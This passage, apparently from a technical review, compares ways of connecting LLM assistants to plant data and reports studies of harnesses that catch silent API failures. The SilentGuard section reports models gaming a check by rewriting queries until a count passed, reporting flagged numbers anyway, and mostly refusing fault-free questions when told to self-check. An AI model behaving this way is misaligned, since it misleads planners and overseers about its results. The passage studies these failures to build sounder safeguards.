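Live data can also change in the minutes between an assistant's first query and its last, as when a technician takes the only remaining bearing partway through the search. The harness could reduce this problem by querying every source for its data as of one fixed time. This works for a historian, which can return its 10:00 readings later in the day, but not for a stock table that holds only the current quantity.

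The delay can be much longer within a conversation. If a planner asks about bearing stock at 8:00 and returns to the subject at 14:00, the morning's result is still in the model's input. Unless the model queries the database again, its answer may rely on stock figures that are six hours old.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested 18 models on such decisions. They wrote conversations for 76 situations, from slow-changing regulations to stock markets, and varied the time before the user's last question. At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear judgments.

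The score is the average of how often a model made a new query when people wanted one and how often it answered directly when they didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%, and most models made more queries whether or not people wanted them. Models also queried more often in longer conversations, so they may have used the number of messages as a rough measure of time.

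A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but had little effect on most of the other models. Extra training on similar cases greatly improved the small open models that received it.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the score penalizes a needless query as heavily as a missed one. In a plant, a needless stock query might take a second or two, while a missed one could send a technician to an empty shelf. The harness could therefore repeat the query for fast-changing data whenever the user asks a new question, rather than leaving the decision to the model.

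### The chiller that used no power

Even complete and current data may not be enough to answer a question. In one AssetOpsBench task, the assistant must give the predicted energy consumption of Chiller 9 in the week of April 27, 2020. It has to retrieve the chiller's earlier power readings, but every reading from April 20 to April 25 is 0.0.

The experts who wrote the task concluded that the chiller was off. In Patel and colleagues' reference answer, the assistant tries to make a forecast and then explains that the data are insufficient. Saying that an answer can't be determined is called abstention. A forecasting program would still accept the zeros and probably predict more of them. That prediction would be correct if the chiller stayed off, but the readings don't show when staff would restart it.

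A reading of 0.0 could also come from a failed sensor, or from software that stores a missing value as zero. An assistant could look for other evidence, such as whether water was flowing through the chiller at the time. If water was flowing and the chiller was cooling it, the zeros would point to a faulty power sensor.

No published study seems to have measured how often compression, lost status flags or wrong time zones lead a plant assistant to a false answer. The closest evidence is *TSQAgent* (2026), a study of how well language models judge the quality of data recorded over time. The models were unreliable at identifying which kind of problem a series had, and weak at comparing amounts. Their judgments consistently improved when they were given tools to do the calculations, both on a purpose-built test and on eleven real datasets. The researchers say that generalizing beyond artificially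 introduced defects is still an open problem, so the improvement may be smaller on real sensor faults.

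## How should the model be connected to the data?

Approved functions are usually the best choice for questions that staff ask every week, because people check the queries before anyone relies on them. But these functions can't answer a question nobody planned for. A model that writes its own queries can attempt any question, and the newest models are right most of the time on a single database. A knowledge graph can make questions that span several sources easier to answer by linking the sources in advance, but the main evidence for knowledge graphs from industrial data is weaker than its headline figures suggest.

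### Three routes to the same five pumps

Suppose again that the planner wants a list of the pumps in unit 2 that have a recent vibration alarm, no open repair order, and a spare bearing in stock.

With free querying, the model reads a description of the tables and writes each query itself. People have to provide read-only access and describe the tables, but don't have to predict the questions. The database rejects queries with faulty syntax or columns that don't exist, but it runs a query that treats postponed repair orders as closed even if the plant counts them as open.

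With approved functions, people have already chosen which columns to use and how to link the tables, so the model can't get those wrong. The model picks a function such as `open_repair_orders`, fills in "unit 2" and gets the result. It can still pick the wrong function or fill in the wrong value.

With a knowledge graph, people first load data from the sources into one database, in which each pump has a link to its alarms, its repair orders and its type of bearing. The model then writes a single query that follows those links, so it doesn't have to match pumps to part numbers when the planner asks a question. But if someone has linked a pump to the wrong bearing, every answer that uses that link will repeat the error. The stock figures are only as recent as the last load, unless the graph software fetches them from the stock database for each question.

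| | Free querying | Approved functions | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people build | Read-only access and a description of the tables | A reviewed query for each kind of question | A model of things and relations, and software that loads each source into it |
| What they maintain | The description | Every function that a change to a table affects | The links, the loading software and the description |
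| Errors it prevents | Faulty syntax and nonexistent columns | Wrong columns, links and formulas | Wrong matches between sources, if the links are right |
| Errors that remain | A valid query that answers a different question | The wrong function or the wrong value | A wrong graph query, or a wrong or outdated link |
| What it can't answer | Anything the sources don't hold | Anything no function covers | Anything nobody loaded into the graph |

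None of the three can produce a forecast or diagnose a fault by retrieving data alone. For that, the assistant needs a separate program.

### Approved functions at a nuclear power company

Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, compared approved functions with text-to-SQL on its own plant data. Its databases have grown through decades of small changes, and most of the staff who would use an assistant can't check an SQL query. *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) describes both systems. Both used GPT-4o, so the model doesn't explain the difference in results.

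The version with approved functions works in five steps:

1. A main agent reads the question. It answers simple ones itself, such as "What day is it today?", and sends the rest to a specialist agent for one subject, such as work orders.
2. The specialist chooses one of its functions and fills in the values.
3. Software checks that each value has the right type, for example that a date is in the expected format. If it isn't, the model tries again.
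4. The function runs its reviewed SQL query.
5. The model turns the result into an answer. If the specialist found nothing suitable, the main agent can try another specialist.

The last step matters because the wording of a question can point to the wrong specialist. A question about how many work orders staff have filed for "SG2" might go to the equipment specialist, because SG2 is a piece of equipment. That specialist has no work orders, so the main agent has to try again. The software limits the number of retries, but when no function fits the question, the assistant still makes several attempts before stopping.

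The check in step three covers only the form of a value. Limiting equipment codes to a list of valid ones, as in Chethan's factory experiment, would be stricter. Jargon makes it harder to fill in the right values, as in the company's example "find all the WRs against 056-SG2 which caused a SDNMDI or TLOR", where WR means work request. Some of the company's abbreviations have several meanings, and putting too many definitions in the instructions can distract the model.

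The text-to-SQL version was a strong baseline. It searched stored examples for a similar question and, if one matched closely, reused its query with new values. Otherwise, the model wrote a new query. A second agent then compared the query's table and column names with those in the database and corrected any that didn't exist.

### Why the automatic scores missed the difference

A language model graded the answers from both versions on three measures, and the scores were almost the same.

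| Measure | Approved functions | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the question | 4.55 | 4.50 |
| Relevance to the question and the retrieved data | 4.60 | 4.50 |
| Faithfulness to the retrieved data | 4.40 | 4.36 |

Plant experts then scored the answers from 0 to 5 against correct answers that people had prepared. They rated the approved functions' answers as clearly more accurate. The text-to-SQL version's answers were often entirely wrong, while the functions' answers were consistently right or partly right.

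The two kinds of grading disagree because none of the automatic measures uses the correct answer. Suppose a pump has two open work orders, but the model's query searches the wrong column and returns nothing. The assistant reports that it found no open orders. This answer addresses the question and matches the retrieved data, so it can score highly on all three measures. An expert who knows about the two orders would give it a 0. De Costa and colleagues explain that an assistant scored well on the automatic measures for accurately reporting that it had no data, even when its own query had failed to retrieve it.

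The experts' verdict is good evidence that functions work better for the questions they cover. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen questions. If the team drew its test questions from the common uses it had written functions for, the test favored the functions. The written results also omit the size of the gap and the number of questions the experts graded. GPT-4o is two years old, so a current model would probably write better queries, though it would still have to work with the same poorly documented tables.

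### The question the functions could not answer

The 2025 version of the system could not use the output of one function as the input of another. In the team's example, which is close to the last clause of the pump question, a user asks how many bearings are available for a piece of equipment. The assistant would have to find the bearing's part number with one function and pass it to the stock function. The team planned to add a reasoning model that would write a plan first.

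No published follow-up seems to report that addition. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, covers a search assistant for manuals, procedures and descriptions of database tables. The assistant answers questions such as which table stores engineering work requests, but it doesn't count the requests. Mercier and colleagues describe it as a precursor to the work on functions, even though their paper came later.

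Their pilot is still useful to anyone who has to write functions for an old database. Nine staff members completed tasks in a median of 8.3 minutes with the assistant and 14.2 minutes without it. Adding short, plain descriptions of tables and fields improved the answers most. The sample is small, but such descriptions also helped in much larger tests of the other two methods.

A site could answer the bearing question without a planning model if an engineer wrote a function that takes an equipment number, looks up the bearing and returns the stock. That would be reliable, but the site would need a similar function for every combination of sources people ask about, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

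### Which functions are worth writing?

Restricting the model to functions doesn't help if the functions are too general. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* compares three setups on 17 business tasks, using four models small enough to run on local hardware.

| What the model could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Functions built for particular business questions | 93.9% |
| A tool that accepts any SQL query | 66.6% |
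| A set of generic database tools | 60.5% |

The generic tools did worse than free SQL, presumably because the model still had to work out how the tables fit together but had less freedom to write a query that combined them. The purpose-built functions contained the links between tables and the business rules, so the model only had to recognize which question was being asked. With these functions, the smallest model, at 3 billion parameters, did as well as any of the larger ones, which is attractive for plants that can't send data outside. Stronger models would probably narrow the gap between free SQL and the purpose-built functions, since they need less help with SQL.

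De Costa and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models chose functions less accurately once they had more than about 20 to 25, and improved when the researchers cut the list from 46 to 19. Dividing the functions among specialists keeps each list short, but choosing a specialist is an extra step that can go wrong. Newer models may handle longer lists. In AssetOpsBench, adding ten irrelevant specialists made little difference.

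The main drawback is the time people spend writing the functions. Ontario Power Generation reduced it by having a text-to-SQL tool draft them for experts to review. Letting a model write queries freely is sensible here, because an expert checks each query before any planner sees its results.

### What the knowledge graph study found

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested the third method on 139 tasks from AssetOpsBench to find out how much the organization of the data matters, as opposed to how the model plans its work. In the original benchmark, the assistant reads sensor records, failure descriptions and work orders from separate files and document stores. To count a chiller's events in 2019, for example, it might have to search many documents and add up the results.

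The graph built from these sources contains 11 machines, 110 sensors, 12 types of failure and 6,256 events. A link from a sensor to a type of failure means that the sensor can reveal it. To list the sensors that can reveal overheating, the database only has to follow the links to that failure.

The model gets a description of the graph and some worked examples, then writes a query in Cypher, a graph query language. The database does the counting and matching, and the model puts the result into words. If the query fails, the model gets the error message and one more attempt. In a third setup, hand-written programs recognize the type of question and answer it without a language model.

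| Setup | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Model works from the original files and document stores | 91 of 139 (65%) |
| Model writes graph queries | 114–116 of 139 (82–83%) |
| Hand-written programs, no language model | 137 of 139 (99%) |

GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed almost the same number of tasks with the graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that how the data is organized matters much more than the model or how it plans. They have an interest in that conclusion because they develop Samyama, the graph database they used, but they publish most of the information needed to question it.

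### How much of the gain comes from the graph?

The 99% figure is weak evidence about graphs. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru wrote the programs for this benchmark's types of question, and 53 of the 139 answers came from programs that returned knowledge built into the code without querying the graph. They acknowledge this ("We wrote the answers") and treat the figure as a ceiling. In effect, it shows how well approved functions can work when their authors know the questions in advance. The functions were also fast, taking 63 milliseconds per answer compared with about six seconds for the newer models.

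The rise from 65% to 82–83% is more relevant, but the 65% is IBM's task-completion score, while the higher figures come from the benchmark's automatic pass mark. When the researchers graded their own runs with IBM's criteria, the scores were much closer.

| System | Task completion | Correct data retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the original data (IBM) | 65% | 77% |
| GPT-4 with the graph | 66.5% | 47.9% |
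| GPT-4o with the graph | 69.3% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.1 with the graph | 70.8% | 51.2% |

For GPT-4.1, the gain shrinks from 18 points to about six. With 139 tasks, a difference of six points could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also inexact, because GPT-4o graded the new runs and Llama 4 Maverick graded IBM's.

The lower data-retrieval scores come from tasks that require a forecast or a search for abnormal readings. A graph query can't run the model these tasks need, so they scored zero for retrieval. Yet GPT-4o met the automatic pass mark on 21 of the 23 time-series tasks, which suggests that the mark was lenient.

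The instructions also changed the results more than the graph did. With the first version of the instructions, GPT-4o passed 55% of tasks, compared with 65% on the original files. The description had given the model general labels instead of the actual field names, so it wrote queries for fields that didn't exist. Correcting the description and adding examples raised the score to 78% and then 83% on the same graph. The researchers made these changes using the same tasks they used for the final score, so performance on new questions could well be lower.

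A fairer test would put the same data, with the same links and an equally good description, into ordinary tables and have the model write SQL. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru leave this to future work. *From SQL to Knowledge Graphs* (2026) comes closer by comparing the two on business questions, where average accuracy was 85.6% for graph queries and 73.5% for SQL. But the researchers also improved the structure of the unstandardized SQL database when they turned it into a graph, so the 12-point gain may come from the cleaner structure, the graph or both.

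Prepared links should still help with multi-source questions, as they seem to have done for Torres and Mills, but well-designed tables can hold such links too. A graph is a more natural choice when questions follow long chains, such as which machines would lose cooling if a particular chiller failed.

Building the links is likely to be much harder in a real plant than in the benchmark, whose data cover a few machines with consistent names.

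### Facts that the model adds to the graph

Some benchmark questions, such as how an electric motor can fail, concern equipment that isn't in the graph. For these, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru let a language model write the missing facts into the graph. The model creates an entry for each type of failure and for the sensors that would detect it, and the software labels every entry as "LLM-derived". Later questions about the same equipment use the stored entries, so the model writes them only once.

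The researchers tried this on 88 tasks about ten types of equipment. The model added 201 entries, and an LLM judge accepted 72 of the 88 answers (82%). The results were worst for electric motors (five of nine accepted) and reciprocating engines (six of ten). The usual problem was that the model left out a type of failure, not that it invented one.

The label is a good precaution, because without it nobody could later separate the model's general knowledge from the plant's own records. But it protects the planner only if it appears in the answer as well as in the database. A query for the names of failures returns only the names, unless someone has made sure it also returns their origin. Without the origin, the planner would see a list that seems to come from the plant's records.

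Storing the facts also makes an error last longer. If a model's answer to one user omits a way that a motor can fail, the next user may still get a better answer. But if the model saves the incomplete list, every later user gets it, and the consistency makes the list look more reliable. The researchers suggest checking stored entries against an authoritative source, such as the international standard for equipment reliability data, but they haven't yet done this.

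A plant could reduce the risk by keeping model-written facts out of ordinary queries until an engineer has approved them. It should also limit these facts to general knowledge. A model's training data may cover how electric motors tend to fail, but it won't show whether a particular motor in the plant has failed, so the model should not fill in missing repair records.

### The case for letting the model write its own queries

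An engineer investigating an unusual fault may ask a question that comes up only once, so it makes little sense to write, review and maintain a function for it. This was one reason Dobrovsky and colleagues let the model write database queries in their assistant for Infineon. They gave the model a list of the fields in the failure-analysis records and one tool that accepts any combination of conditions. Using one tool instead of a separate tool for each field also kept the instructions short.

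The results don't show that this is reliable. The best setup averaged 3.6 out of 5 on 15 questions, as graded by a language model, and the models tested are now very old. Worked examples made the answers worse, because the models copied job numbers from the examples into their queries. But examples greatly improved results in AssetOpsBench, so a site should test their effect on its own questions.

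Newer models write much better queries. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a database tool and up to eight queries per question. The model correctly answered 95.6–97.4% of 227 questions on databases published after its training data ended. High scores on older public tests may partly reflect memory, because the same model could reproduce 48–92% of the reference queries in those tests word for word without seeing the database.

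The model scored only 77% on a set of older public questions. Faulty reference answers may partly explain the low score. Ma and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 52.8% of the entries in one subset of the same benchmark. The new questions may also have been easier.

Each of these questions concerned a single database. Assistants did much worse on the Data Agent Benchmark, where every question requires at least two. The tests and models differ, but the contrast suggests that the main difficulty for the strongest models is now combining messy sources rather than writing SQL. Approved functions or prepared links are most valuable for combining such sources.

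### What a good description can and cannot fix

Free querying improves when someone writes down what the data mean. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 100 questions about a retailer's data. The models answered 46–51% correctly with only a list of tables and columns, and about 68% when they also had a short document of definitions and rules. One rule was that "inventory" means the latest daily count, not the sum of the daily counts. A plant's document might define which statuses make a repair order "open".

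The assistants in the Data Agent Benchmark lost little accuracy without descriptions, but they could explore the databases themselves. The retail models had one attempt and could not explore the data first. An assistant may also be unable to discover a plant's conventions from the data, so it is safer to write them down even for an assistant that can explore.

About a third of the retail answers were still wrong when the model had the document, because it can misapply a rule it has read. A stricter approach is a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines as a formal mapping between business terms and the database. With a semantic layer of this kind, the model chooses from defined measures and categories, and ordinary software writes the SQL. This is similar to giving users a set of approved functions, but with more ways to combine them.

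Ganz and Perigaud (2026) of dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, compared this approach with free SQL in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*. The test has only 11 questions about an insurance company's data. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for Cube, another company that sells semantic layers, report that on data the dbt Labs team had prepared for the purpose, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.2% with the semantic layer and 90.0% with free SQL. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 100% and 84.1%, respectively.

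Preparing the data may have helped more than restricting the model. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports that a model writing SQL freely scored 64.5% on the original tables. If that model was also Sonnet 4.6, preparing the data added about 25 points and restricting the model to the semantic layer added another eight. Muller-Molina's company sells a competing product, but this figure favors neither method.

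The type of error matters at least as much as the score. The semantic layer usually gave no answer when it failed, whereas free SQL usually gave a wrong number that looked right.

### Coverage against control

The same test shows that this safety limits which questions the assistant can answer. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* reports that three of the 11 questions needed links between tables that the semantic layer couldn't express. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* reports that, on the original data, the layer scored 0% on those three in both years, because a better model can't use a link that nobody has defined. On the same questions, free SQL rose from 48% with GPT-4 to 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to a summary by TextQL, another company in this market. The layer could answer the three questions only after the team had prepared extra tables.

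So free querying improves with stronger models, while approved functions improve mainly when people add more of them. But 70% accuracy still means a wrong answer about three times in ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on if the user can check the result. An engineer who reads SQL and is exploring a fault may prefer an uncertain answer to none, but a planner deciding which pumps to shut down may not.

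Some systems combine the two. *Data Service Composition in Cyber-Physical Systems Adopting LLMs* (Izzi, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one, COSMADS, on a simulated cardboard-box factory. People write and document functions for the cameras, machine sensors and databases, and the model writes a short Python program that combines them. Unlike Ontario Power Generation's assistant, COSMADS can pass one function's result to another. To report defects and operating speed for one cutting tool, for example, the program looks up the tool's camera and sensor chip, then passes their identifiers to other functions.

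The researchers tested language models with 12 simulated functions on five questions suggested by factory operators, each also asked in ten other wordings. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two other models did well on the two simplest questions. The hardest question needed six functions. Most models did poorly on it, and even the best, Mistral Large, got relatively few of the rows right. Using reviewed functions had removed the errors inside each step, but a model could still combine the steps incorrectly. Newer models would probably do better, but five questions are too few to measure how much better.

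Another option is to try the restricted method first and use free querying for the remaining questions. Memon and colleagues built a small local model that fills in a fixed form for each query. The form could express about 85% of the questions in one public test. When a second component flagged the local result as uncertain, the system passed the question to Claude Opus 5.5, which could write any query. The local model handled nearly half of the 227 new questions.

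A plant could do the same with approved functions, as long as each answer states whether it came from a reviewed query or one the model wrote. An answer of "five pumps" deserves more trust if the query was reviewed. Engineers could also use the log of questions that no function could answer to decide which function to write next.

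## What can catch a wrong answer before someone acts on it?

Software outside the model can catch some wrong answers, and it works best when it withholds a doubtful figure instead of just warning the model. In one comparison, seven models gave a wrong count in 74% of runs on a faulty database. Warnings hardly changed this rate. Withholding the count cut it to under 2%, though the assistant more often replied that it couldn't determine the answer. Cited evidence and a reviewing agent can catch other errors. Showing sources to users helps a little, but most people don't open them.

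### Filters that a database ignores

The Carnegie Mellon monitor compares an answer with the data the tools returned, so it can't catch an error when the tools returned data for a different question. Suppose a planner asks how many repair orders in unit 2 are open, and the assistant uses a filter named `state` when the correct name is `status`. Some systems return an error, but others ignore the unknown filter, count every repair order in unit 2 and report success.

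In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) surveyed 15 public research APIs, for collections such as gene databases and article archives, to find out how common this is. They sent each API a correct filter and two or three plausible wrong names for it. Ten ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count without a warning.

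The largest error was in ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times as many. Smaller errors are harder to notice. For example, iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, and few readers would question either number.

Six of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested, with no error. Three dropped a filter if its value contained a typo, such as a badly written date. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent failure. The researchers chose mistakes that seemed likely to cause trouble, so the survey doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. It also didn't cover plant software.

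### A check that doesn't need the correct answer

Dip and colleagues' software, SilentGuard, detects an ignored filter by sending extra queries to the same database. Its main check uses simple arithmetic. The records that meet conditions A and B, plus those that meet A but not B, must equal all the records that meet A:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose unit 2 has 120 repair orders, of which 30 are open. A working database returns 30 open orders and 90 that aren't open, which add up to 120. If the database ignores the condition on whether an order is open, both queries return 120. The sum is then 240, not 120, so at least one reply must be wrong. The harness can detect this without knowing that the correct answer is 30.

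SilentGuard repeats the check for each condition, so a request with three conditions takes six extra queries. If a check fails, the harness sends the original request once more. If the check fails again, the harness removes the count from the reply and sends the model a message that the number could not be verified. The model can try another query, but the harness accepts only a count that has passed the checks. After rejecting two answers, the harness replies that the count cannot be determined.

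Lists get a similar test, in which every record must meet the filter, no record may appear twice, and the list's length must match the total that the database reports. If an API publishes its valid filter names, the harness also rejects any other name before the query runs, much as Chethan's software rejects invalid station codes. SilentGuard can learn further rules from earlier replies, such as which values a field normally contains. Those rules can be wrong, so a reply that breaks one triggers only a warning.

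### Warning the model or withholding the number

For a controlled test, Dip and colleagues built a catalog of 400 artificial records and gave it six faults. One fault ignored a filter, another never reported more than five records, and another treated "and" as "or". The faults persisted, so repeating a query returned the same wrong number. Seven open models answered 36 questions under each fault and again with no fault. Every question asked how many records met two or three conditions.

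| What the harness did | Wrong count | Correct count | No count given | Correct when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warned the model and let it abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

A short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" worked very well for some models and hardly at all for others, with error rates from 0% to 59%. When the harness withheld the count, no model's error rate exceeded 4%.

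Without the check, permission did almost nothing, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong. Having an LLM judge inspect each reply did not help much either. Even when the harness blocked every reply the judge rejected, about 71% of answers were wrong, because a wrong count looks just like a correct one. Once the judge also received the results of the extra queries, blocking cut the rate to 6.1%. The harness therefore needed both evidence of a fault and the ability to act on it.

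SilentGuard also withheld some correct counts. One of the six faults made the database ignore the word "not", which can make the check's own query return a wrong result even when the original count is correct. This probably explains most of the fall in correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%.

Three newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, were just as vulnerable. Without protection, they gave wrong counts in 70.2% of faulty runs on average, compared with 0.5% with SilentGuard. Sol had the highest unprotected error rate, at 89.4%, but a warning alone reduced it to 11.3%. Luna's error rate rose slightly with a warning, from 59.0% to 63.2%. A site would therefore have to test whether its own model acts on warnings, and test again whenever it changes the model.

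Telling the three models to run the check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5%, but their accuracy on fault-free questions fell from 92% to 20%. The researchers think the models mostly refused to answer. When SilentGuard ran the check instead, accuracy on fault-free questions was 98%.

### Why models report suspect numbers

The models usually had evidence that the count might be wrong. The LLM judge that received the extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulty runs, but when its verdict was only advisory, the models still reported the flagged number in 77.4% of those cases. After a warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, but 60% of the wrong answers did not mention the warning.

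Dip and colleagues conclude that models give a number by default. They cite earlier research that found training and scoring reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. Allowing models to abstain had a large effect, which supports this explanation. The wording of the questions may also have contributed, since each asked for a reply in the form "count=" followed by a number. A plant could create the same pressure by telling its assistant to return a single figure for a dashboard.

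Whether the model can still see a count that failed the check also matters. In another version, the harness accepted only counts that had passed but left the failed count visible. Wrong answers rose to 8.8% for the open models and 33.9% for the GPT-5.6 models. In about half of the open models' wrong answers, the model had kept changing its query until a different count passed, then reported that count as the answer to the original question.

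### What abstention costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by abstaining rather than by finding the right ones. Dip and colleagues estimated from their combined results that, if faults affected a quarter of all tasks, the models would answer 67% of tasks with SilentGuard, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong.

Out of 100 questions, a planner would get about 65 correct answers and two wrong ones with SilentGuard, compared with 68 correct and 22 wrong without it. Nearly all the answers the planner loses are wrong. The planner would still have to find answers to the remaining 33 questions another way.

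Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses λ points. In the faulty runs with counts, SilentGuard reduces correct answers by 14 percentage points and wrong answers by 72 percentage points, so it scores higher whenever λ is above 14/72, or about 0.2.

Withholding answers works less well for lists. Under five faults that the researchers added after finishing the design, it cut wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but it also cut correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%. Withholding is therefore worthwhile only if λ, the harm of a wrong list relative to the benefit of a correct one, is above 1.9. This result is closer to the pump question, which asks for a list.

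The team also tried a version that recalculates a failed count a different way. On the original faults, it answered correctly in 57.3% of runs and wrongly in 3.0%. But on six new faults, 49 of its 216 answers were wrong repairs that it had marked as verified. SilentGuard gave wrong answers to 53 of the same 216 tasks, all under faults that its check couldn't detect, but it didn't replace any count with a wrong one.

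The overhead is modest. A faulty run took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used nearly three times as much text, but it needed no second model. The LLM judge took 47.2 seconds.

### What the count check misses

The protection was weaker on real APIs. Dip and colleagues gave the seven open models documentation for nine public APIs, with one filter name slightly altered in each. Without protection, 89.8% of answers were wrong. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3% and raised the share of correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Most of the improvement came from rejecting invalid filter names, which on its own left 21.0% of answers wrong. A model can correct its query after an invalid filter name is rejected, so the assistant often answered correctly instead of abstaining.

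Most of the remaining errors involved four APIs that put filters inside a longer search text, where the harness couldn't check their names. Errors can also get through when a valid filter has a badly formatted value. When iNaturalist's documentation gave the wrong date format, the API ignored the date. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

Checking that the counts add up to the total misses some errors. Suppose 8 of the 120 repair orders are for pump P-10, but the database also matches every code that begins with those characters, such as P-101. It might count 30 orders for P-10 and 90 for everything else. These still add up to 120, so the wrong count passes. The check also can't detect a condition missing from the query. If the model omits the restriction to unit 2, the counts can still be consistent, but they will cover the whole plant.

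A uniformly stale copy of the database would also pass the check. The researchers didn't test this, but it follows from the arithmetic. Suppose the copy dates from last night, when 30 of the 120 orders were open, and staff have closed ten since then. The copy still returns 30 open, 90 not open and 120 in total, which add up, but only 20 orders are now open. In a related test, the researchers built an API that returned wrong but mutually consistent counts, and the check detected only 2.8% of them. To detect an old copy, the harness would need outside information, such as the time of the last update.

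The check can also reject correct counts. If ten of the 120 orders have no status, a database may leave them out of both groups, so the counts add up to 30 + 80 = 110 instead of 120. Another query for the blank entries would fix this, but SilentGuard doesn't send one. Live data can also cause false alarms if someone closes an order between two of the queries, though repeating the request would often clear them.

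Many plant questions don't involve a count or a list. A request for one sensor's latest temperature, for example, is a lookup by identifier, so there are no items to total as a check. Researchers who examined the documentation of 13 public APIs found that all 43 search and list operations allowed an exact check, but only five of 16 lookups by identifier did.

### Answers that must cite a record

Another approach is to require the model to identify the data behind its answer. *IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) does this for maintenance questions. The system first divides sensor data into episodes, each covering one machine over a fixed period, such as the 24 hours before a failure. Each episode contains every sensor's average, extremes and trend, along with details such as the hours since the last maintenance. It also has its own identifier and a reference to the original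 file and row.

A knowledge graph lists 63 types of failure and the sensors that would reveal them. For questions about what would happen after maintenance, a statistical model estimates the risk of failure before and after the maintenance.

The language model must reply in a fixed format that names the episode and the measurements it used. Ordinary code then checks that the episode exists, that it contains those measurements, and that any file and row in the reply match. If an answer fails a check, a safety gate sends it to a person for review.

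The researchers tested the system on four public datasets, including ones on aircraft engines and hydraulic equipment. They compared it with the same models working from a short prose summary.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini, alone and with the system | Claude Sonnet 4, alone and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Cited records and measurements exist | 47%, 89% | 44%, 89% |
| Diagnosis matches the expert-approved one | 62%, 94% | 59%, 95% |
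| Claims in the explanation that the data confirm | 12%, 67% | 12%, 74% |

Ten experts also rated 22 question-and-answer pairs without knowing which system had produced them. They found severe overclaims in 28% of the responses from the model alone and in 2% of those from the full system. The sample is small, and some improvement was almost certain because the model alone had only a prose summary and therefore little to cite. Removing the citation rule from the full system is a fairer test of the rule, and doing so reduced the share of explanatory sentences that the evidence supported from 72% to 42%.

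Even with the full system, between a quarter and a third of the claims could not be confirmed. One reason is that the citation check tests whether the cited measurements exist, not whether they support the explanation. Two sample answers in Shyalika and colleagues' appendix cite the same 24 hours of data from the same machine. One links the data to a bearing or rotor fault that causes vibration, and the other to a blockage that raises pressure. Both references are valid, but a technician would start the repair in a different place for each explanation.

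The system also scored 88–91% at predicting whether maintenance would raise or lower the risk of failure. This score measures agreement with the statistical model that had supplied the prediction, so it doesn't show how often the prediction was right. The researchers are preparing a pilot to test the system in use.

### A critic that reviews the work

A critic agent reviews what an assistant has done before the user gets the answer. Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture*, included one in a system called MAKA, which recommends adjustments to the machines that cut titanium rotor blades. One agent interprets the request, another does all calculations with fixed tools, and a third searches a knowledge graph of machining research. The critic then checks four things:

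- The answer addresses the user's question.
- Every number comes from the output of a tool.
- Every rule or limit from the knowledge graph cites an entry there.
- The recommendation is physically plausible and within safety limits, such as the largest permitted tool adjustment.

The critic can accept the answer, send it back with instructions or pass it to a person. After a set number of attempts, it must pass the case to a person even if the answer still has problems.

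To test the critic, Hoang and colleagues removed some of the instructions about which tools a task needed. Six fairly small models attempted 75 questions each, once with the critic and once without. The researchers measured tool choice with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the assistant omits a necessary tool or calls an unnecessary one. The critic raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.67. In 61% of the runs with missing instructions, the assistant omitted a necessary tool without the critic but called every necessary tool with it.

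This is good evidence that a critic can repair an incomplete process. It doesn't show how many final answers were correct, because an assistant can choose the right tools and still misread their results. The version without the critic also couldn't try again, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts alone.

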